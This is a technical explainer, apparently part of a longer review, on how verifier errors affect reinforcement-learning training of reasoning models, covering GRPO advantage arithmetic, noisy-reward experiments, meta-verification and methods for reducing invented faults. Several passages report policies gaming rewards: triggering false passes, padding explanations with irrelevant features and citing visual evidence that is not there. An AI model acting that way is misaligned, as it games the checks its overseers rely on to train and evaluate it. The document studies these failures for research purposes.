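On the text-dominant version of MathVerse, however, the final policy scored 51.65% with the copy from step 60 as its verifier. This was 10.03 points lower than with the specially trained verifier and 6.73 points lower than the policy before training, working without a verifier. On MMMU, the choice of verifier changed the score by up to 6.44 points.

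The geometry scores may have stayed stable because training used geometry problems. But MathVerse also contains many geometry problems, so familiarity with the subject can't be the whole explanation.

The fall on MathVerse does not prove that the policy abandoned correct reasoning, because some of these verifiers managed the conversation badly. The copy from step 120 often identified an error and then ended the attempt before the policy could fix it. Combined with the test instruction to wait for confirmation, this could lower the score of a policy whose own reasoning was sound. The results show that the pair still depended on its verifier at test time. Testing the guided policy alone would help reveal how much of that dependence training had built into the policy itself.

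None of the experiments described here directly measures how much a policy learns to obey its verifier. To do that, researchers would need to train matched policies with the same answer key, give one of them a known share of false critiques during training, and then count how often each abandons a correct step after the same false objection.

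## What does a false verdict teach the policy?

Through the reward route, a false verdict can change the policy even if the policy never reads the critique. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem, four of them right, and the reward is simply the verifier's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With correct verdicts, each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the verifier rejects one of the right attempts, the mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.484. The advantages become:

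- +1.29 for each of the three right attempts that passed
- −0.77 for the right attempt that the verifier rejected
- −0.77 for each of the four wrong attempts

The update now discourages the wrongly rejected attempt as much as the wrong ones. The mistake also changes the other seven advantages, so the wrong attempts get a milder penalty than they should. With a false pass, the approved wrong attempt gets +0.77, the same as the right ones, and the three other wrong attempts get −1.29.

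On hard problems, one false verdict can decide the whole update. If only one of the eight attempts is right and the verifier rejects it, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from its one success. If all eight are wrong and the verifier approves one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65.

### How a tiny penalty becomes a large one

The earlier Guided Verifier example showed that GRPO can turn a small penalty into a large negative advantage when every answer is right. The effect is strongest when the verifier flags only one attempt. Suppose all eight attempts are right, but the verifier falsely flags one of the five steps in one of them, so that attempt earns 0.98 and the others earn 1.00. The mean is 0.9975 and the standard deviation is about 0.0066, so the flagged attempt's advantage is −0.0175 / 0.0066, or about −2.65. That is more than two and a half times the −1 that a wrong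 answer gets when half the group is right. Sun and colleagues don't give this calculation, but it follows from their reward formula and their group size of eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so one low score among eight gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the gap is 0.02 or 0.8. Without the division, the flagged attempt would get −0.0175, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right would get −0.4.

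In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), Pang, Ye and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation for a related reason. They gave more weight to questions that people find hard to check, to make the penalties for wrong answers larger. Every attempt at a question has the same weight, so the division would have cancelled it.

Groups in which every answer is right become more common as the policy improves. If the verifier falsely flags each right step with a 1% probability, independently of the others, about 33% of such groups will contain at least one false flag among their 40 steps. At 5%, about 87% will. The answer key gives every attempt in these groups the same score, so the false flags determine the entire update. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, can make the harmful update smaller but doesn't reverse its direction.

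The division also shrinks large differences, which may sometimes protect the policy. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 5 points for one fixed response and −1 for anything else. After training, 48% to 53% of outputs exploited the reward with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. They attribute the difference to GRPO's normalisation. But DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally keeps the same division, reached 67.2% with the smallest model, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

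### How much error can the reward signal survive?

Training averages over many verdicts, so occasional mistakes need not change its direction. A right attempt earns the reward with a probability of 1 minus the false-rejection rate. A wrong attempt earns it with a probability equal to the false-pass rate. The difference between the two is the signal factor, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-rejection rate

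Subtracting the group's mean removes the reward that right and wrong attempts have in common, so the policy can learn to tell them apart only from the difference in their average rewards, J. For the language-model verifier tested on MATH-500, described earlier, J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, about 0.50.

Rad and colleagues derived what J predicts for GRPO when errors are random:

- If J is above zero, the share of wrong attempts shrinks. Training is slower than with perfect verdicts, and takes roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5.
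- If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the policy doesn't systematically improve.
- If J is below zero, training makes wrong attempts more common.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, and reversed some of the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

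| J | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matched the prediction in every row. The results don't establish the stronger claim that noise changes only the speed of learning, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. That claim also depends on the training method. Many systems, including Guided Verifier, add a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that this penalty makes final accuracy depend on J.

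The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false passes do more harm than false rejections. However, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on school arithmetic, according to a later paper on verifier errors. The policy's starting accuracy might explain the disagreement. When few attempts are right, false passes cause many of the rewards to go to wrong attempts, while a verifier that makes only false rejections rewards only right ones. For a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong attempts in groups of eight is 0.75 with only false rejections and 0.60 with only false passes. For a policy that is right 87.2% of the time, the two figures swap. These figures come from the GRPO formula, not an experiment.

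### Why the tolerance has limits

The October 2026 survey by Gupta and Joshi covers several more experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the verdicts were correct. When they reversed the verdicts on 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the model didn't learn.

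Other models were less resilient. Reversing the verdicts on 30% of questions made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, although J was still 0.4. In other experiments, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Part of that drop may be due to the training setup, which had no clipping.

How errors are distributed also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) corrupted the results of code tests. When they reversed every verdict in up to 15% of groups, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of normal training. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

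A good result on MATH-500 may also be weak evidence that the reward was accurate. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one proposal is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance for false verdicts may not extend to other model families.

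J can also fall during training if the verifier stops recognising an improving policy's mistakes. For example, a verifier that rejected 16.2% of right answers and caught only 17% of wrong ones, the rate reported earlier for a strong model's errors, would have a J of about 0.01, leaving very little signal. The two rates come from different verifiers, so this example is only illustrative.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

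J is an average, so it doesn't show whether errors follow a pattern. Three kinds of error have different effects on training:

- Random errors occur independently of what is in the problem or the attempt, once we know whether the attempt is right.
- Some systematic errors recur in situations that the policy can't bring about, such as questions with a wrong entry in the answer key.
- Other systematic errors depend on something the policy can write, so training can teach the policy to produce them.

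Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated these effects using sums of three to six decimal numbers, whose answers a program can always compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four attempts at each question. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when the verdicts were accurate. The researchers then introduced one type of verifier error at a time.

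Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false rejections usually had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid them. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its J was close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

False passes that the models could learn to trigger had much worse effects. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close, its false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and accuracy stopped improving. With another learnable error, OLMo's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with accurate verdicts.

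The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those above the true value or only those below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced worse results, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably pushed the model towards consistent overestimates or underestimates, whereas the two-sided range kept its errors centred on the right answer.

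To explain why some learnable errors were worse than others, Egashira and colleagues defined an error's **conditional advantage**:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y_i), summed over the attempts y_i in S_t

Here t is the feature that triggers the false pass, S_t is the set of attempts that contain it, and A* is the advantage each attempt would have with accurate verdicts. C(t) is positive if attempts with the feature are better than average and negative if they are worse.

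When a feature was common, a positive C(t) tended to produce a plateau, because the policy could adopt the feature and still reason correctly. A negative C(t) led to collapse, because training rewarded reasoning that gave wrong answers. Rare features with a negative C(t) usually disappeared before they did much harm.

Real model judges can cause the same failure. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed after the policy found outputs that the judge wrongly approved.

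Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger tend to do less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the incomplete code tests mentioned earlier inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the undeserved reward did not grow over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys were more harmful. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes, which lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the training labels were affected and by 9.8 points when all were.

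### Which kind of error is a hallucination?

A verifier's hallucinations are usually systematic. Sun and colleagues ran their verifier at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely next token, so the same image and steps would produce the same verdict every time, apart from small numerical variations. Some hallucinations may still behave like random errors and largely cancel out over many attempts, if trivial changes in wording trigger them and they affect right and wrong reasoning equally.

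Sampling more attempts does not correct the error when a verifier misreads an image. In the baseball example, each bucket holds five balls, but suppose the verifier always counts six and its verdict is the entire reward. If four attempts count five and four count six, the verifier rejects all the correct attempts and approves all the wrong ones, so J is −1 for that image. Taking 800 attempts instead of eight would only give a more precise estimate of an update that teaches the policy to count six.

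If the verifier makes the same mistake on every picture of a certain kind, the policy receives the same wrong feedback throughout training. The verifier could still have a J of 0.5 across the whole dataset, so the policy might improve overall while getting worse on those pictures. None of the experiments described above tested this directly.

A rule-based checker's errors can cluster within a group of attempts at the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures across eight such attempts. By a standard statistical formula, eight verdicts with that correlation contain about as much information as 1.7 independent verdicts. Some of the correlation may come from the problem's difficulty, which is the same for every attempt.

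Guided Verifier's answer key protects it from the worst version of the baseball case. When half the answers in a group are right, the right attempts would still get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, even if the verifier falsely flagged one step in every right attempt and none in the wrong ones. The misreading matters more when every answer is right, because if the verifier flags only the attempts that explicitly state the correct count, the update will discourage stating it.

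Whether the policy can learn to trigger a hallucination depends on what the verifier invents. The policy can repeat an invented rule, like the false half-angle rule in the circle problem, whenever the verifier tends to approve it. The policy can't change a picture, but it can learn to describe it the way the verifier misreads it. This is easier if the two models share a base model and already make similar mistakes. Zhu and Kang's experiment is probably the closest parallel, since their wrong labels also came from errors the policy was inclined to make.

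### Right answers with invented evidence

A policy graded against an answer key can be rewarded for invented evidence as well as bad logic. Yao and colleagues describe a policy that answered a chart question correctly and earned a high reward, although it cited visual evidence that was not in the chart.

In their main experiments, a model had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, some harmless and some risky. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with three rewards. The first scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The second added a keyword comparison with a reference answer. The third also looked for keywords that suggested the model had used evidence from the image.

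A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged how many outputs exploited the reward without meeting the task's aim:

| Model size (parameters) | Form only | Answer keywords added | Visual-evidence keywords also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer reduced the problem at every size, but the keyword check for visual evidence made it worse again. A policy can mention an object in the picture without using it in its reasoning, or mention one that isn't there. The check therefore wrongly passed invented evidence, which the policy could learn to produce.

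Using a vision-language model to check the evidence seemed to help, reducing the rate of exploitation on chart questions from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the verifier's reliability made the difference, but the comparison also changed the task from safety questions to chart questions. The same model checked the evidence during training and judged the final outputs, so if it had hallucinated support for a claim both times, the evaluation would have missed the error.

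Training on accuracy can also leave behind mistakes that are harder to notice. Pang and colleagues asked people to check claims about images within 20 seconds, then separated the obvious false claims from those that people often missed or were slow to spot. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for accuracy alone raised its score from 66.0% to 82.6% on questions about obvious errors and from 37.9% to 58.9% on questions about hard-to-spot ones. This removed about half of its mistakes in the first group but only a third in the second.

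### Comparing a verifier with an exact standard

In most tasks, nobody can calculate exactly whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where this can be calculated. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine a decision. The policy must explain a decision, and its true score measures how well the features it cites match those that mattered.

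The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with each of several flawed verifiers. The exact program scored the same outputs, but its scores did not affect training. The policy's true score was 0.731 at the start. The final scores below come from 96 explanations of decisions under rule sets not used in training. Where two figures are given, they come from two runs.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | Final true score |
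|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks whether the explanation leaves out relevant features | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature as cited or not cited 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| The same, 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
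| Uses rules that are missing one entry | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision did not penalize irrelevant ones. In its first run, it gave the final policy an average score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The reward had taught the policy to pad its explanations with features that played no part in the decision. In one case, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. One would expect a verifier that hallucinates support for a policy's claims to have the same effect.

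The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, usually giving every attempt in a group the same reward because almost all attempts stated the right decision. As a result, the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

In this task, random error rates of 15% and 30% left the final scores below the starting score and about as low as those from the verifier that encouraged padding. A 15% error rate for each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations, so it is much noisier than a 15% error rate for whole verdicts. The result also depended on the training method. In an earlier run at 15% without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, the score collapsed to 0.083.

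The verifier's **selection error**, the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, was a better predictor of damage. GRPO depends mostly on how explanations are ranked, and a verifier can score them all too low and still rank them correctly. Training with the language-model judge, which had a selection error of 0.09 and scored explanations slightly too low, did no measurable harm, but that result comes from one judge and one run. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

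Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the padding experiment ten times with other software, models and settings. True scores were lower with the flawed reward than with exact rewards in all ten repeats, and the drop was more than twice its standard error in seven. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, far below the 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

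## How can a verifier be trained not to invent faults?

A verifier rewarded only for accurate scores can earn the full reward even if it invents faults. Shao and colleagues found this loophole while building DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing system released in November 2025. To fix it, they added **meta-verification**, which checks whether the faults a verifier reports exist and justify its score.

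### Full reward for an invented fault

Their first verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A language model had written the proofs, for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503 contest questions. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score, s′, came to the experts' score, s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A second factor, R_format, was 1 if the review contained a summary of issues and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

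Suppose the experts scored a proof 0.5 because it omitted one case. A verifier that also scores it 0.5, but cites a division by zero that isn't in the proof, gets the full reward of 1. Training then makes that review more likely, including the invented fault. If the proof is correct, a verifier that invents a fault and scores the proof 0.5 still gets half the reward.

### Meta-verification, step by step

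Shao and colleagues closed the loophole in four steps:

1. They trained a verifier on the scores alone, as above.
2. Mathematicians graded its reviews. A review got 0 if all the faults it reported were unfounded and 0.5 if only some were. It also got 0.5 if the faults were real but the review misdescribed something or gave a score that didn't match its findings. Otherwise it got 1.
3. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade reviews in the same way. It reads the problem, the proof and the review, lists what is wrong with the review, and gives it a grade, R_meta.
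4. They trained the verifier with all three factors multiplied together:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

They also trained this verifier to grade reviews, so the finished model can do both jobs.

The grading rules ignore missed faults. A review that finds nothing wrong with a terrible proof still gets an R_meta of 1, and only R_score penalises the mistake. The table shows how the two factors combine when the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no errors:

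| Experts' score | Verifier's review | Reward without R_meta | Reward with R_meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reports the real fault, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Reports the real fault and an invented one, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Reports only an invented fault, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Reports no fault, gives 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Reports an invented fault, gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying the factors makes approval the safer choice for a verifier that suspects a fault but can't find it. On the proof with a score of 0.5, the verifier gets a reward of 0.5 for approving and 0 for inventing a fault. Meta-verification could therefore reduce false alarms partly by increasing false passes.

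### What the improvement from 0.85 to 0.96 measures

On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the verifier didn't simply start approving everything.

Since each grade is 0, 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.85 means that 15% to 30% of reviews lost marks, and an average of 0.96 means that 4% to 8% did. Some may have lost marks for poor wording or a mismatched score, so the share with invented faults could be lower.

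The grades came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward. The verifier might have learned to report faults that this particular meta-verifier accepts, including invented ones, and the measurement would count that as an improvement. New grades from mathematicians would show whether this happened, but Shao and colleagues do not report any. They also don't report how often the verifier rejects correct proofs, which would be a direct measure of false alarms.

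One of their results is weaker evidence of few false alarms than it appears. In a large search for proofs of olympiad problems, the proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 of the model's checks, but the search continued for up to 16 rounds until it found a proof that did so. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time, but there would be a 91% chance that at least one of 64 correct proofs did.

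### Teaching the policy to review itself

Shao and colleagues extended the same reward to the policy. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the proof and the self-assessment together:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the product of R_score and R_meta for the policy's review of its own proof, where R_score compares the policy's score with the verifier's. A policy that writes a worthless proof and accurately describes its faults earns 0.24. If it calls the proof correct, or gives it a 0 for invented reasons, it earns nothing. A policy that writes a correct proof but invents a fault in it earns 0.76 instead of 1.

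This gives the policy practice in telling real faults from invented ones, a skill it would need to reject false objections. Shao and colleagues did not test whether the skill carries over to objections from another model.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

The verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up with an improving policy. In their last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic labelling procedure. The verifier reviews each proof n times, and every review that reports a fault goes through m meta-verification checks. A review is confirmed if most of the checks find that the fault is real. If at least k of the reviews with the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the proof's label. If no review that reports a fault is confirmed, the label is 1. They discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

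The choice of k matters because each additional review is another chance to invent a fault. Suppose a correct proof gets 16 reviews, each with an independent 5% chance of inventing a fault that survives the vote, and all such reviews give the same low score. With k set to 1, the proof would get a false label 56% of the time. With k set to 3, that falls to about 4%, although about half of such proofs would be sent to the experts or discarded. This protection depends on the reviews' errors being independent. If the verifier and meta-verifier both misjudge the same step, most of the reviews may agree on the same invented fault, and the next verifier will be trained to treat it as real.

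Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the automatic labels in good agreement with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

### From 19% to 4%?

Ball (2025) gives a more direct figure for *CAPE*, a method from the company Superficial Labs for training models to follow explicit rules. For qualities that a program can't check, such as whether an argument is sound, Ball trains verifiers on written scoring guides and uses the same three-factor reward. Ball states that verifiers invent issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it.

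These figures come without a sample size, a test procedure, or an account of who decided which issues were invented. "19% of the time" could mean 19% of reviews or 19% of individual issues.

The figures also don't show whether the verifier learned to invent fewer issues. Ball uses meta-verification both in training and to delete unconfirmed issues from finished reviews, so the drop from 19% to 4% may come partly or wholly from the deletions. Suppose a verifier reports 100 issues, 19 of them invented. Deleting 16 of the invented ones leaves 3 out of 84, or about 4%. Deleting 17 of the invented ones and 33 of the real ones leaves 2 out of 50, also 4%, but removes 41% of the real issues the verifier found. The paper doesn't report how many real issues meta-verification removed. The drop is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than the precise numbers make it seem.

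### Marking the fault on the picture

A meta-verifier is another language model, and it can hallucinate too. For images, a program can do part of the meta-verifier's job. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to decide whether a picture matches a description and, if it doesn't, to draw a box around the part that is wrong. A program then compares the verifier's box with a labelled one.

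The comparison uses **intersection over union**, the area that both boxes cover divided by the total area that either covers. The verifier earns a reward of 1 if this ratio is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the labelled box is 10 units square and the verifier draws one of the same size 2 units to the right, the overlap is 80 and the total area is 120, so the ratio is 0.67 and the verifier earns the reward. If it draws the box 3 units to the right, the ratio is 70/130, or 0.54, which is too low.

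Half the training examples contained faults, which Zhang and colleagues made in two ways. In some, GPT-5 changed a detail in the description and marked the corresponding region of the picture. In others, software erased an object from the picture but left the description unchanged, and the marked region was where the object had been. The second method is less likely to mislabel an example because it doesn't depend on a language model to find the fault.

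They compared this with a version in which the verifier explained the fault in words and another model, Qwen3-4B, judged whether the explanation matched a reference. The verifiers started from Qwen3-VL-8B, and the test of their verdicts was a benchmark called ViVerBench:

| Training | ViVerBench score | Faults located, synthetic images | Faults located, real-world images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 37.5% | 32.5% |
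| Verdict and text explanation | 0.670 | not reported | not reported |
| Verdict and box, one combined reward | 0.671 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Verdict and box, separate rewards | 0.680 | 78.0% | 72.5% |

Boxes and text explanations effectively tied. Zhang and colleagues conclude that boxes are better, but boxes led by only 0.001, and text led by the same margin, 0.662 to 0.661, with an older 7-billion-parameter verifier. The advantage of boxes is that their reward needs no second model. Checking a box took about a thousandth of the time needed to check an explanation, and each training step took 8.7 minutes instead of 11.1.

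Training improved the verifier's ability to find faults much more than its ability to judge whether there were any. With separate rewards, it located about twice as many faults as before training, but its ViVerBench score rose by only 0.026. Its score rose from 0.489 to 0.565 on counting tasks, the kind of judgement that went wrong in the baseball example, but fell from 0.420 to 0.380 on mazes.

The experiment doesn't show whether the trained verifier reports fewer faults in correct images, because all 400 images in the location test were faulty and ViVerBench's overall score mixes false alarms with false passes. A box also can't represent every kind of hallucination. It can show where a verifier miscounted the balls, but it can't show that the verifier's theorem about angles was false.

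### Why train the verdict and the location separately?

With the combined reward, the verifier gets no reward on a faulty image unless its verdict and its box are both right. If it wrongly approves the image, it gets no feedback on where the fault was. Zhang and colleagues show that combining the rewards multiplies the average training signal for location by p, the probability of a right verdict, and cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to at most p times its value under separate training. At an accuracy of 65%, the ratio would be at least 35% lower.

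Their solution is to use each faulty image twice. The verifier earns a reward only for its verdict on one copy and only for its box on the other. The advantage remained when they gave both methods the same batch size, so it didn't come from processing more examples at once.

The choice may also affect false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose a verifier thinks an image is faulty with probability p, and would place the box correctly in a fraction q of faulty images. Under the combined reward, it expects to earn pq by reporting a fault and 1 − p by approving. It should report a fault only if

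p > 1 / (1 + q)

With the untrained model's q of 0.375, the threshold for reporting a fault is 73%, compared with 50% when a separate reward covers the verdict. The combined reward therefore encourages the verifier to report a fault only when it is fairly sure, much as R_meta does for proofs. Separate rewards remove this incentive, so a verifier could become more accurate overall and still raise more false alarms. Reporting accuracy separately for correct and faulty images would show whether this happened.

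### Planting errors in captions

Developers know exactly where an error is if they inserted it themselves. In *ViCrit*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with detailed human-written picture captions averaging 196 words. GPT-4 changed one phrase in each to something plausible but false, such as a different colour or number. The model being trained then had to find the altered phrase, and a program checked its answer by matching the text. The method produced 875,000 training examples.

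Training on them raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 21.9% to 35.6% on a benchmark of 607 similar captions that people had checked. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the score rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%. The averages conceal large changes in both directions:

| Type of planted error | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 12.5% | 38.8% | 26.3% | 40.0% |
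| Colour | 23.8% | 46.3% | 36.3% | 48.8% |
| Spatial relation | 9.9% | 6.2% | 28.4% | 17.3% |
| Text in the image | 45.6% | 21.5% | 54.4% | 25.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to an imbalance in the training data. These losses would matter a great deal for a verifier in visual mathematics, which has to read labels and work out where each point lies. Even so, the training raised MathVerse scores from 44.5% to 46.3% for the smaller model and from 53.3% to 59.8% for the larger. The models also mentioned fewer nonexistent objects when describing pictures, and the share of captions containing such an object fell from 26.4% to 21.0% for the larger model.

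Those tests measure what the model invents when it answers questions and writes captions, not when it reviews someone else's work. The task is also incomplete as training for a verifier, because every caption contains exactly one planted error and the model never learns to recognize when nothing is wrong. The benchmark can't measure false alarms because it contains no correct captions.

The reward can also be wrong when the original caption contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues corrected some of these mistakes in the benchmark, but they don't describe doing so in the training set. If a model points out a genuine error there instead of the planted one, it gets no reward for its answer.

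Wang and colleagues tested this method only on captions, but it could also train a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. Developers could insert one false visual claim into some correct chains of reasoning and leave others unchanged.

### How many examples should be free of faults?

The training data for the Guided Verifier system has the opposite balance. Sun and colleagues trained their verifier on CoRe, a set of 2,792 conversations in which a guide helps a solver through a geometry problem. CoRe labels 24,946 of the solver's steps as valid and only 1,406 as hallucinated.

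| Training data | Share of examples without a fault |
|---|---|
| ViCrit | 0% |
| OmniVerifier-M1 | 50%, or 33% if each faulty image counts twice |
| CoRe | 95% |

Training a verifier on data with as few faults as CoRe should make it more likely to approve, which means fewer false alarms but more false passes. The only direct evidence comes from Kong and colleagues' proof verifier, described earlier, which rejected far fewer valid proofs after they added correct proofs to its training data. Sun and colleagues don't report either error rate for their verifier, and they list robustness against false alarms as future work.

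GPT-4o judged each step ten times to produce the labels. Sun and colleagues marked a step as valid if at least seven judgements approved it, marked it as hallucinated if three or fewer did, and discarded the rest.

Taking ten votes from one model filters out its occasional errors but not its consistent ones. If GPT-4o approves a valid step 90% of the time, the chance that three or fewer of ten votes approve it, which would label it as hallucinated, is about one in 100,000. If GPT-4o misreads the diagram and approves that step only 10% of the time, the vote will label it as hallucinated 99% of the time.

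Because valid steps are so common, even a low rate of consistent labelling errors would do disproportionate harm. If GPT-4o consistently rejected just 1% of the valid steps, about 250 of the 1,406 steps labelled as hallucinated would be valid. Nearly a fifth of the verifier's examples of faults would then train it to flag valid steps. At 2%, the share would be more than a third. Sun and colleagues don't report a comparison with human labels, so the actual share is unknown.

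CoRe also has the loophole that meta-verification closes. GPT-4o judged the solver's steps, but neither it nor any of the filters checked the guide's explanations of what was wrong with those steps. A guide could therefore reject a bad step for an invented reason, and the verifier would learn to write that reason.

### Are better reasoners better verifiers?

Sun and colleagues tested whether a policy that learns to solve problems also learns to verify, which would make special training unnecessary. They used each of the saved copies of the policy described earlier as the verifier for the finished policy. On MathVerse, every copy did worse than the verifier trained on CoRe, which scored 51.07%, and the best copy was the one with no reinforcement learning.

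Sun and colleagues found evidence that training a model to solve problems with a verifier's help doesn't teach it to do the verifier's job. They conclude more broadly that verifying and reasoning are "orthogonal", or independent, skills, but general ability still seems to matter, because GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash both beat the trained verifier on MathVerse without any training on CoRe. Size alone helped less. As verifiers, the untrained Qwen3-VL-32B scored 50.84% and QVQ-72B scored 49.87%, and on MMMU both trailed the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier by more than six points.

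The trained verifier also had an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because the policy had received that verifier's comments throughout training but none from the other verifiers. The test measured only the final answers, so it doesn't show whether CoRe reduced false alarms.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to right answers

Another approach judges a critique by what happens next. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, had one model answer a question, a second criticise the answer, and the first revise it. They kept the answering model fixed and trained the critic, first testing three rewards on school arithmetic:

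- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
- The change in correctness, which is +1 for a repaired answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 for no change.
- 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The first two made the critic too conservative, so it spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. With the third, it repaired more wrong answers but did not reliably spoil fewer right ones. Under all three, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

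A short calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose the critic assigns probability p to an answer being wrong, and an objection is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Under the first reward, objecting raises the expected reward only if p is above 1/2. The second reward has the same threshold, because it only subtracts the original answer's correctness, which the critic can't change. The third gives 1 for a repaired answer but subtracts only 0.2 for a spoiled one, so objecting raises the expected reward whenever p is above 1/6. A critic that follows this incentive will object to many answers that it rates as probably right.

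These rewards also fail to penalize false alarms that don't stop the policy from reaching the right answer. In the angle EOD problem, the verifier rejected a true statement but the policy still answered correctly, so that critique would have earned the full reward under the first scheme.

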